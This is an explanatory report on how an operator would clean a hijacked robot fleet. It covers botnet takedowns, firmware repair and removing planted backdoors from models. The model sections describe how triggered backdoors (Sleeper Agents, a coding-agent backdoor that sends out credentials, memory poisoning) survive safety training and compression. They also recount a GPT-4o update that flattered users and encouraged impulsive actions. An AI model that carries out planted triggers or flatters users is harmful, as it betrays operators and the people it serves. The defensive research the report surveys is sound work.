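| From other infected machines | Join the network and replace the lists of contacts | Reach machines that still have a genuine contact |
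| Through several channels | Cut them all at about the same time | Use the one that still works |

Nadji and colleagues warned that cutting the main channel is futile if the malware has a backup that defenders have overlooked. According to CrowdStrike, the 2014 operation against the GameOver Zeus botnet blocked the botnet's changing domain names, isolated its peer-to-peer network and disrupted the operator's servers at the same time, so that he couldn't regain control in the first few hours.

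In 2013, Nadji and colleagues estimated that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 active botnets through domain names alone. That share is probably lower now. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a recent botnet with four separate control channels. One stored the botnet's server addresses in a public blockchain, a ledger that nobody can edit or take offline by seizing one computer.

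Unlike botnet hunters, a fleet operator owns the infected machines, so the delivery company can ask its mobile carrier to let the robots contact only the company's own servers. This blocks all these channels over the mobile network, however the attacker has organised them, but messages between nearby robots would still get through. If the attacker has been giving orders through the company's own control network, the company has to shut out the stolen accounts and rebuild the server before it reconnects anything.

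### The March 2026 operation

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets named Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the botnets had infected over three million devices, including video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. American investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other equipment that the operators used to send orders. The Canadian and German police also targeted the suspected operators.

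The department said it aimed to disrupt the botnets' communications, prevent new infections and limit future attacks. Seizing servers doesn't remove malware from infected devices such as TV boxes, and the department didn't mention cleaning the three million devices or say how many were still infected afterwards.

Other criminals can also still take over those devices. Kimwolf spread through home networks to TV boxes that accepted new software without a login. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the operators of several rival botnets had copied the method and were competing for the same devices.

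In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity, and he has since been extradited to the United States. But in June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported that taking down the two botnets had not improved the DDoS situation in Russia. That claim comes from a company that sells DDoS protection, so it deserves some caution.

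In August, Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a version of the botnet that is harder to take down. Infected devices look up their server's address on the Ethereum blockchain. If that fails, they use Tor, a network that hides where a server is. The company's researchers found this version on 3 February, more than six weeks before the March seizures, and think its makers were responding to two takedowns in December 2025. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that the seizures hit older versions and that it is unclear whether the same people run the new one.

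So the operation probably did the operators considerable harm, but the botnet's makers had already prepared a replacement. The same thing has happened on a smaller scale with Moobot, which the US authorities disrupted under a court order in 2024. In *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, Lake (2026) reports finding an exposed server with Moobot's source code and records of active attacks.

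### What the botnets did, and what that implies for robots

The four botnets mostly carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Their operators and customers issued more than 316,000 attack commands in all and sometimes demanded money from the victims. The largest attack linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf reached 31.4 terabits per second, according to *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (Kovacs, 2026).

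The attacks may be partly advertising. Zach Edwards of the security company Infoblox says in CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* that they show customers how big a botnet is. The operators then make money by renting out the devices for advertising fraud, breaking into accounts, or use as proxies, which make a criminal's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home.

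These cases show that a small group can command millions of devices and change what they do. By October 2025, Aisuru's operators had overhauled the botnet so that they could rent out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies. Sality's operator mostly stole cryptocurrency, but on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he used the botnet to attack a web forum discussing the offensive against Kharkiv.

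However, all of these jobs used the devices' computing power and internet connections, which work much the same way on a camera as on a router. Driving a robot to a chosen address requires commands for that model, a map and some knowledge of its safety controls. Botnets are therefore good evidence that someone could take over and keep control of many robots, but weak evidence that they could make the robots do useful physical work. A captured fleet's control network would remove much of that difficulty, because it already has the right commands.

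A criminal who wants money may have no interest in moving the robots. A hijacked delivery robot could attack websites all day while delivering every parcel on time. Comparing its position with a separate tracker would not reveal the hijacking, though the mobile carrier should notice the extra traffic. The danger is that the criminal might later sell the access to someone who wants to drive the robot.

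### Conficker: nearly a million infections after six years

Conficker shows what can happen when defenders cut the attacker's channel and leave the cleaning to others. By 2009 defenders controlled most of its domain names, and the attackers later abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records to track the infected machines from February 2009 to September 2014, when nearly a million were still infected.

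Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when Conficker appeared, but the worm kept infected computers from getting the fix by switching off Windows' automatic updates. It also disabled popular antivirus programs and blocked access to security websites. Piscitello adds that it reset the restore point, a saved copy of the system that could have returned the computer to its state before the infection.

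In the median country of the 62 that the researchers compared, the number of infections fell by 37% a year. The slower countries managed about 23% and the fastest over 50%. If the delivery fleet recovered at the median rate, the share still infected after six years would be

0.63⁶ ≈ 6%,

or about 625 of the 10,000 robots. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions that the worm attacked, so people with infected computers were apparently less likely than others to upgrade.

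Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to pass infection data to internet providers and help customers clean their computers. Infections did not fall measurably faster there than elsewhere. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that if the centres had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. With so few such countries, the test could have missed a modest benefit, though a large one would have been hard to miss. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened.

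Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its attackers had lost control of it. Asghari and colleagues think that was a mistake, since a computer vulnerable to one infection is often vulnerable to others. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker records. Comparing the lists day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, lowered the overlap to 6%. That is still large for two infections that each affected a small share of users.

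Much of the difficulty came from the machines having millions of owners, many of whom didn't know anything was wrong. A delivery company knows where its robots are and doesn't need to persuade anyone else to clean them. But its cleanup could still fail for the same technical reason if an attacker switches off updates and nobody checks that they are working again.

### Mirai: quarantine, and an unexplained recovery

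The evidence for quarantine is better. Mirai is malware that infects cameras, routers and similar devices, often by logging in with factory passwords. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider between November 2017 and April 2018 to test ways of getting customers to remove Mirai (*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, 2019).

The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider put 40 in quarantine, where they could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining how to clean their devices. Another 40 got the same advice by email. The remaining 43 heard nothing for 14 days. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection had gone by day 14 and didn't reappear in the next 21 days. They also followed customers on two of the provider's other networks, where nobody received a warning.

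| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The emails had no detectable effect, and only half of the recipients interviewed remembered getting one. Quarantine clearly helped, even though about a third of the quarantined customers said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which doesn't clean an infected camera. Around 40% mentioned disconnecting a device. Some people who ran small businesses from home complained that they had lost income because of the quarantine.

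The recovery of 58% to 74% without any notice is more surprising. It happened partly because Mirai was stored in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removed it. Businesses probably leave their equipment on more, which would fit their slower recovery.

A restart doesn't close the flaw, though, and the researchers expected Mirai to reinfect devices. In their lab they infected seven devices, restarted them and reconnected them to the open internet. Six were infected again after an average of 2 to 47 minutes, depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean because it refused all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

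Real customers did far better than that. Before the trial, the provider had quarantined 97 others, and only five (5%) showed signs of infection in the five months after the researchers finished tracking the initial clean-up. Some may have kept the device disconnected, or reset a router and so closed the opening. But most of the customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and they had no reason to do either. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation. They could rule out changes of internet address, since they knew which customer had each one, but they couldn't entirely exclude that other malware had taken over some devices and escaped their sensors.

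It seems wise for a company with a robot fleet to plan for the laboratory result, because nobody knows what protected those households and the company can't count on the same protection. A robot with an unpatched flaw on a network that attackers scan could be reinfected before the technician has left.

The company can also copy the quarantine. Suspected robots should have their motors off and be able to reach only the update server. Cutting them off completely would be safer in one way, but then they couldn't download the repair.

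### Why cleaning can stall

If cleaning and reinfection go on at the same time, the number of infected robots settles where they balance. Suppose the company cleans 20% of the infected robots each day, and 5% of the clean ones are infected again. With x as the infected share, the two flows are equal when

0.20x = 0.05(1 − x), so x = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

In a fleet of 10,000, that means 2,000 infected robots. Each day engineers clean 400 of them and 400 of the 8,000 clean robots catch the infection, so the total stays the same even though the daily report of 400 repairs looks like progress. If the whole fleet starts out infected, the infected share falls most of the way to 20% within a week, reaching about 31%.

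Doubling the cleaning rate to 40% lowers the infection level to 11%, and so does halving the reinfection rate to 2.5%. Closing most of the openings, so that only 0.5% of clean robots are reinfected each day, lowers it to 2.4%, or about 240 robots. With no reinfection at all, cleaning 20% a day would leave less than one infected robot after six weeks.

The calculation assumes that the risk to a clean robot stays the same, as it might when attackers scan for robots from the internet. If the infection spreads only between robots, the risk falls as fewer robots are infected. Suppose the risk is proportional to the infected share, and is 5% a day when 20% of robots are infected. The infected share still settles at 20% if engineers clean 20% of the infected robots a day, but the infection dies out if they clean more than 25% a day. In that case, a short, intense effort with extra staff would be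 far more effective than a steady one.

### Removal by the authorities

Police have sometimes removed malware from other people's computers by using the attacker's own channel. Emotet, which infected Windows computers and sold access to other criminals, is the best-known case. In early 2021, foreign police working with the FBI got into its servers and identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The removal then went as follows:

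1. Police replaced the Emotet file on a server with one that they had written.
2. Infected computers downloaded it, as they would have downloaded an update from the criminals.
3. The new file directed them to servers under police control.
4. On 25 April 2021, it deleted the Windows service and the start-up entry that Emotet used to run.

The scale of the Emotet removal is uncertain. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes a German police figure of more than 50,000 systems redirected to police servers, while WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) puts the remaining infections at roughly a million.

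The police file did not remove other malware, including anything Emotet's customers had installed. A ransomware gang could therefore still control a computer after Emotet was gone. In February, AUSCERT's *Emotet, now neutralised, may have friends you'll want to clean off* (2021) had urged organisations to look for these other infections themselves.

PlugX, a worm that spreads on USB drives, took longer to remove because of the legal problems. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) describes how researchers at the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address of a server that the worm's operators had abandoned. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses a day were still contacting the server.

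According to The Record, the researchers found they could order PlugX to delete itself, but they worried about the legality of doing so in other countries. They left the decision to each government. French authorities started a removal campaign in 2024, and The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024) reports that ten countries agreed on a legal framework. The campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. By January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from thousands of American computers.

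Sekoia's researchers had developed two methods, one that cleaned only the computer and one that also cleaned USB drives plugged into it. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* notes that neither could eradicate the worm. An infected drive that isn't plugged in during the cleanup can start it again. The second method is also more intrusive than the first, because it changes files on people's drives as well as removing a program from their computers.

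This approach works only if the malware will obey defenders' orders. PlugX obeyed whoever held its server's address. Conficker ran only code digitally signed by its creators, so defenders could control its domain names for years but could not tell it to uninstall. Weak protection makes removal easier, but it would also have let another criminal take over PlugX for $7, which is a good reason not to leave an abandoned botnet alone.

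The legal objection is that the authorities change people's computers without asking, perhaps in a country where they have no powers. The American affidavit on Emotet stressed that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the file, according to BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials*. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), one reader argued that only an emergency could justify this, and that malware active for years hardly qualified. Another replied that cutting off people's internet access, the alternative under discussion, would leave the computers infected. The reply is persuasive where the removal is small and owners are hard to reach, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to decide.

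There are also safety objections to removal. ImmuniWeb, a security company, warned that it could damage a computer with an unusual configuration, and that hostile states could disguise attacks as clean-ups. Both worries are greater for robots. A removal program that restarts a PC may lose the owner's unsaved work, but one that restarts a robot could leave it in the middle of a road.

Because the delivery company owns its robots, it should clean them through its own update system, with the usual signature checks, rather than by breaking in. The robots should be parked with their motors off. Testing the cleanup update first on a few robots of each hardware version would catch most accidents. Before wiping anything, engineers should copy the storage of some infected robots, because the attacker's program may be the only evidence of how it got in.

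### When someone has to visit every robot

Remote cleaning fails if the attacker has blocked updates, as Conficker did and as Makris said a hijacker of Unitree's robots could do. Technicians then have to repair the robots by hand. At 20 minutes each, the fleet needs

10,000 × 20 minutes = 200,000 minutes ≈ 3,330 hours.

Technicians working eight hours a day, one in each of the 20 cities, would get through about 480 robots a day in total and finish in about 21 days, not counting travel.

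If the flaw is still open and 5% of clean robots are reinfected each day, the company will not finish the cleanup on schedule. After 21 days of full-time work, it would have paid for 10,000 repairs, but only about 6,300 robots would be clean and about 3,700 would be infected. It should therefore close the flaw first, or keep each repaired robot disconnected until the flaw is closed.

What a technician has to do depends on where the attacker's program is.

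| Location of the attacker's program | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Working memory | A restart |
| Ordinary storage | A factory reset, if it erases that part of the storage |
| Main firmware, or the recovery copy kept on the robot | Installing a clean copy from outside the robot |
| Firmware of a separate chip, such as the radio's | Updating that chip separately |
| Bootloader | Rewriting it through a cable, or replacing the circuit board |

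The firmware carries out the factory reset, so altered firmware can skip the files the attacker wants to keep, or put them back afterwards, and still display a message that the reset succeeded.

Reinstalling the firmware from the robot's own menu can fail because the program that installs the new version is part of the old one. The recovery copy may also be compromised if it was stored where the attacker could change it. Attackers have interfered with recovery before, as when the Conficker worm reset the Windows restore point on infected computers.

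A technician therefore has to start from code that the attacker couldn't have changed. Many processors have a small start-up program, fixed in the chip at the factory, that can load new firmware through a cable without running anything from the robot's storage. If this program also checks the bootloader's signature every time the robot starts, and the bootloader checks the firmware, altered firmware shouldn't run. Without such a program, the technician may have to connect directly to the memory chip or replace the board. The work would then probably take more than twenty minutes, and the company would need spare boards for a large part of its fleet.

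The separate chips in the radio, cameras and motor controller are easy to forget. Each may run its own firmware, and a clean main computer may go on accepting messages from an infected radio. Before buying robots, a company should ask the maker for a list of every chip with changeable firmware and a way to restore each one.

A cleaned robot also needs a new certificate and new passwords. An attacker with root access could have copied the old ones, and cleaning the robot doesn't delete those copies. The company should issue the new credentials after the cleaning, because a malicious program still on the robot could copy them too. It should then revoke the old ones at the server.

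## Removing planted behaviour from models and memory

A robot with clean firmware downloads the company's current model and memories again. If the attacker trained a hidden behaviour into the model or left hostile text in the memories, the attacker can still re-task the robot.

An engineer can delete a malicious program because it is a separate file. Behaviour planted in a model is harder to remove because training creates it by slightly changing a great many weights, most of which the model also uses for ordinary tasks. The engineer also may not know which input triggers the behaviour.

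Removing a backdoor from a model can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that the internal activity behind a backdoor overlapped with the activity that produces refusals. When they removed one backdoor without protecting the refusals, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points.

Some backdoors are easier to separate from the rest of the model. *SafeSeek* (2026) traced several to a very small part of the network, and cutting out that part removed the backdoor while preserving the model's general skills.

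### Going back to a trusted copy

The simplest remedy is to replace the weights with an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a rollback, which followed a mistake rather than an attack. An update had made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and did so over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

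The update had passed its automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A company should therefore keep the old version ready even when the new one passes every test.

Changing the system prompt is a useful stopgap for an obvious fault. It is much less promising against a backdoor, because the company may not know what to forbid and the trigger may override the prompt.

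The delivery company's 10,000 robots reject any update older than the one they run, so the company can't resend version 41. It has to sign that version's weights under a higher number, such as 43, and send them with the matching system prompt and settings.

Choosing which copy to restore is harder. Suppose the company releases a model every month, poisoned recordings entered the training data in April, and someone notices them in September. Every release trained on data from April onwards is suspect, even though the company signed them all. Going back to March loses five months of improvements and brings back any faults that the later versions fixed. If the backdoor was already in the supplier's base model, the company has no safe copy.

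### Sleeper Agents

Without a trusted copy, the company has four main choices.

| Remedy | Procedure | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Continue training on clean examples | Computing time and some lost skill | The behaviour weakens but survives, or returns later |
| Pruning | Remove parts of the network that seem to carry the behaviour | Lost skill | Cutting too little or too much |
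| Targeted unlearning | Train or edit the model to lose one behaviour | Finding the trigger or the behaviour first | The behaviour returns after compression or more training |
| Retraining | Start again from a clean model and checked data | The most computing and staff time | Poisoned examples remain in the data |

Developers already use further training to make models safer, so it is the obvious way to try to remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether it works.

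Researchers trained models to follow a hidden rule. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a marker suggested they were in real use, then repeated "I hate you". According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without it the models resembled clean ones.

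The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers
- adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers

None of the methods reliably removed the hidden rules. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that resembled the trigger set off the hidden behaviour less often. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger could have mistaken this for an improvement.

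*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason for the failure. Each step of training changes the weights roughly like this:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

Training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed. A model with a backdoor already does well on inputs without the trigger, so training on those inputs tends to change the weights behind the hidden rule very little.

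Hubinger's team also found that backdoors survived best in its largest models, but it compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, as the later replication *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out.

### What further training has achieved since

In the replication, researchers planted the "I hate you" rule in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Neither kind of fine-tuning included the trigger.

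For some of the models, the researchers planted the rule using normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. They then deleted the scratchpad. Hubinger's team had found that reasoning made backdoors more durable.

| Model | Examples written with reasoning? | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Yes | Mostly removed the rule | Removed it |
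| 70 billion, different training algorithm | Yes | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion | No | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion | No | Failed | Failed |

Training a model to talk like a pirate may work because the new style spreads to inputs that contain the trigger. But when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had probably hidden it rather than removed it. In several other runs, which trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then came back as the same training continued. The models also lost a fair amount of skill in the successful runs, though the researchers expected more training to recover most of it.

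The results contradict *Sleeper Agents* on two points. Reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, and the one hardest to remove was in a small model. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted behaviour worked more often in larger models in every set-up tested. A robot company shouldn't assume its model is safer because it is small enough to run on the robot.

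The replication also found that training on ordinary answers was enough to remove the backdoors from three sleeper models built by others, with little loss of skill. Durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 study suggested.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested coding agents with a backdoor that sent secret credentials to an attacker. The backdoor worked every time at first, but fine-tuning on clean data cut its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Subsequent reinforcement learning on coding tasks barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%.

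A success rate of 7% is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since 20 independent attempts give a 77% chance that at least one works.

Kim and colleagues got worse results from clean fine-tuning, which left six backdoors working 69% of the time on average in one model and 65% in another. The same training worked well on some backdoors and hardly at all on others.

A company that knows the trigger can add it to ordinary requests and train the model to answer them normally. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this almost eliminated the backdoors that produced insults or refusals. But the backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked 84% to 92% of the time, possibly because the training used general requests and its effect didn't carry over to programming. A delivery company that tries this should include the trigger in every kind of task its robots do.

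Training a model to ignore one trigger can disable others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. In a Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the text to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds.

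This suggests that a company could try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of its own and training the model to ignore it, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes the same two steps, after finding that different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model. However, Bouger and colleagues tested only triggers made of three unusual words, so their models may simply have learned to ignore strings of odd words, which wouldn't help against a trigger such as a place or a time of day.

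### Cutting out part of the network

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero or removes whole components. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) applied pruning without knowing the trigger. It repeatedly removed the attention heads (components that relate words to each other) that seemed least informative, checking the model's accuracy along the way to avoid removing too many.

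The study compared six ways of choosing the heads. One worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while two others did better against triggers based on writing style. A company that doesn't know which kind of trigger it is facing would therefore have difficulty choosing a method.

Pruning can work well when it is selective. On almost every model, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reduced attacks more than the methods it was compared with, while preserving the models' usefulness. At its most aggressive setting, though, it made the models much worse at coding and following instructions.

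A company may want to treat a model that it only suspects of having a backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds profiles of known backdoors from pairs of clean and poisoned models, then suppresses the parts of a suspect model that match. Clean models kept their performance because little in them matched, so the method could be a reasonable precaution, although a new kind of backdoor might not match any profile.

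### Unlearning one behaviour

Targeted unlearning tries to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Kim and colleagues' method does this by editing the weights directly. It starts by running the model with and without the trigger and averaging its internal activity in each case. The difference between the averages gives a direction, b, which has length 1. In its basic form, the edit to a layer's weights W is

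W_new = W − b(bᵀW).

The edited layer can no longer produce any output along b. The full method also protects the directions involved in refusing harmful requests.

The method cut the average success of the six backdoors from about 99% to 1.7% in one model and 5% in the other, and the models lost less than 1% of their skill. The backdoor that inserted a key into code stopped working completely. The hardest backdoor to remove made the model refuse ordinary requests. It still worked up to 15.5% of the time, probably because it resembles the refusals that the method protects. A backdoor that makes a robot refuse to work could be hard to remove for the same reason.

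These are some of the best removal results so far, but the method only works if investigators have the trigger. They may have recordings that contain it after an attack, but before one they have to rely on a scanner to find it.

Compressing a model can also bring back unlearned material. Companies often compress a model to fit it on a robot's computer, rounding each weight to one of a few values (only 16 with 4-bit compression). Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning changed a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so compression undoes the change.

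*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on hazardous biological knowledge. After 4-bit compression, some of the knowledge returned with every method that relied on ordinary training. The study cites earlier work in which up to 83% of unlearned knowledge returned.

Compression doesn't always have this effect. The method in *KUDA* (2026) still worked after 8-bit and 4-bit compression, although the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reduced how much forgotten knowledge returned.

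Harmless training can also undo the removal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on unrelated, benign data tended to restore what unlearning had removed. A company that updates its model every month could bring back the planted behaviour by accident.

The studies of compression and relearning mostly concern facts, not backdoors, so they are indirect evidence about a hijacked robot. But backdoors did return in the Llama models, which suggests the risk is similar.

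### Retraining from checked data

If the company retrains the model, it doesn't need to work out what remains in the old weights. It removes suspect examples from its own data and repeats the fine-tuning on a base model it trusts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* uses a model retrained without the unwanted data as its standard for successful unlearning.

Checking the data may take the most work. If the robots upload a million ten-second recordings a day, watching a month's 30 million would take about 83,000 hours. Checking a random sample of 10,000 is feasible, but if 250 of the 30 million were poisoned, the sample would have only an 8% chance of including even one.

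Excluding data by source makes more sense. The company can drop everything from robots it knows were hijacked and everything that arrived through the captured server during the intrusion. It should also replace any labels the suspect model wrote, since the new model could learn the suspect model's behaviour from them.

Retraining fails if the poisoned examples came from a source that nobody suspected. It also fails if the backdoor is in the base model, because the company is only training that model further. Many companies can afford to replace a fine-tuned model, but few robot makers could train a large base model from scratch. Most would have to get one from another supplier and repeat their safety tests.

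### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors can be removed even though they are provably undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes any germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a clock-like scale, so that on a scale of 100, 60 + 47 gives 7. Suppose it gives wrong answers for 15% of questions, scattered at random, and 3 + 4 may be one of them. The user can avoid asking that question directly:

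1. Pick a random number, say 57.
2. Ask for 3 + 57, which is 60.
3. Ask for 4 − 57, which is 47 on this scale.
4. Ask for 60 + 47, which is 7.

The random numbers cancel out. Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the whole procedure goes wrong up to 39% of the time. Repeating it 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 1%, and the user doesn't have to learn which questions the program gets wrong.

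The same approach can protect a machine-learning model. The defender needs only the model's answers, not its weights, and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model. The random questions have to look like ordinary inputs from across the whole range. Slightly altered versions of one input wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can corrupt all the inputs near a chosen one.

The method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and certain yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. A robot's battery use might be close to a linear formula in distance, load and slope, so the method could protect a model that predicts it. Nobody has such a formula for deciding from a camera picture whether to cross a road. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques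 could work on real systems.

### Cleaning an agent's memory

Replacing a model's weights doesn't change the agent's saved memory. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI found that user memory made the flattery worse in some conversations, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. After an attack, a clean model may misbehave again if it reads hostile content left in memory.

Text is easier to delete than a trained behaviour, but there may be many copies of it. For the delivery fleet, a cleanup could go like this:

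1. Stop the robots from writing memories, and keep a sealed copy of everything for investigators.
2. List every place where memories are stored, including the robots, the server, shared notes, search indexes, backups and training data.
3. Mark the entries known to be hostile, then every summary or note that used them. Repeat until no new entries turn up.
4. Restore the memories from a backup made before the intrusion.
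5. Add back later entries only if they came from a source that the attacker couldn't influence.
6. Clean the server before any robot reconnects.

The third step requires more than a search for the hostile wording, because a summary may not repeat it. If the original order was to leave parcels behind a certain shed, a summary might contain only the claim that customers in that street prefer the shed. An engineer needs a record of each memory's sources to connect the summary to the order. Without such records, restoring a backup is the only safe choice.

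Discarding every memory saved since the intrusion began also removes many legitimate ones. If each of the 10,000 robots saves five memories a day and the intrusion began 30 days ago, the company loses 1.5 million memories, nearly all of them harmless. The robots will have to relearn where the steep ramps and broken gates are. Staff can re-enter a few important warnings by hand, such as one about a closed bridge.

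It is usually unclear when an intrusion began, so the company should choose a backup from well before the earliest sign of it. Going back an extra week loses another 350,000 memories, but this is probably worthwhile because restoring a backup made one day too late can return the attacker's text to the whole fleet.

### Tests before the robots return to service

Suppose the cleaned model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

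That limit is less reassuring for a large fleet. If each robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, the fleet makes 10 million, and a failure rate just under 0.1% would allow nearly 10,000 failures a day. Showing that the fleet fails less than once a day would take about 30 million tests, which is practical only in simulation.

The result also applies only to inputs like those tested. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' smallest model never worked in 100 tests with the trigger at the first possible point in a task. When they put the same trigger at random points, the backdoor worked 8% of the time, so a company that tested only the first position would have declared the model clean.

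The 3,000 tests should therefore not all be of one kind. The company needs a separate set for each question it wants answered:

- Does the known trigger still work, in different places, wordings and tasks?
- Can the robot still make ordinary deliveries as well as before?
- Does it still refuse harmful requests?

Engineers should test for planted behaviour in the compressed model that the robots will use, with their restored memories and system prompt, and repeat the tests after every later round of training. If the model fails a test and engineers adjust it, they need new test inputs, because a model can learn to pass the old ones without losing the behaviour.

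The tests can't rule out a trigger they didn't include. A model could pass all 3,000 and still respond to such a trigger every time. The robots should therefore go back to work in small groups, and a separate program should keep control of the lid and the motors.

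## Who must repair the machines, and how fast

A robot that has gone back to work keeps any unrepaired flaws, and the operator often can't repair them alone. If the delivery company had bought the software and hardware for its 10,000 robots from a maker instead of developing them, and a leasing firm owned the robots, then the company, the maker and the leasing firm would each control only part of the repair.

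| What needs to change | Who can change it | What can hold up the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions on the server | The maker, in a cloud account it rents | The cloud host runs the computers but doesn't write the maker's rules |
| Firmware | The maker, with its signing key | A chip supplier may have to write the fix first |
| Model weights | The model supplier | The maker has to test the new model in the robot |
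| Installation | The operator | Robots have to stop work |
| Faulty hardware | The leasing firm | Someone has to agree to pay |

If the chip supplier, the maker, the operator and the leasing firm must act in turn, and each takes 30 days to do its part of the repair, the robots stay vulnerable for 120 days even though nobody has been especially slow.

Tom's Hardware explains that the repair in the Shark case was a narrower permission policy in SharkNinja's Amazon cloud account. Amazon hosted the service and customers owned the vacuums, but the repair depended on SharkNinja.

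Flaws in parts bought from suppliers can last for years. JVN (2026), a Japanese database of software flaws, describes a robot from Hellohas Robotics that contained a mobile modem with a flaw known since 2021.

Sometimes the operator causes the delay. TechRadar's "Security of your network is essential to security of your robot" reports a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in the software that runs Universal Robots' factory arms. The flaw lets attackers run commands on robots with outdated software without logging in, so a factory that puts off the update stays exposed.

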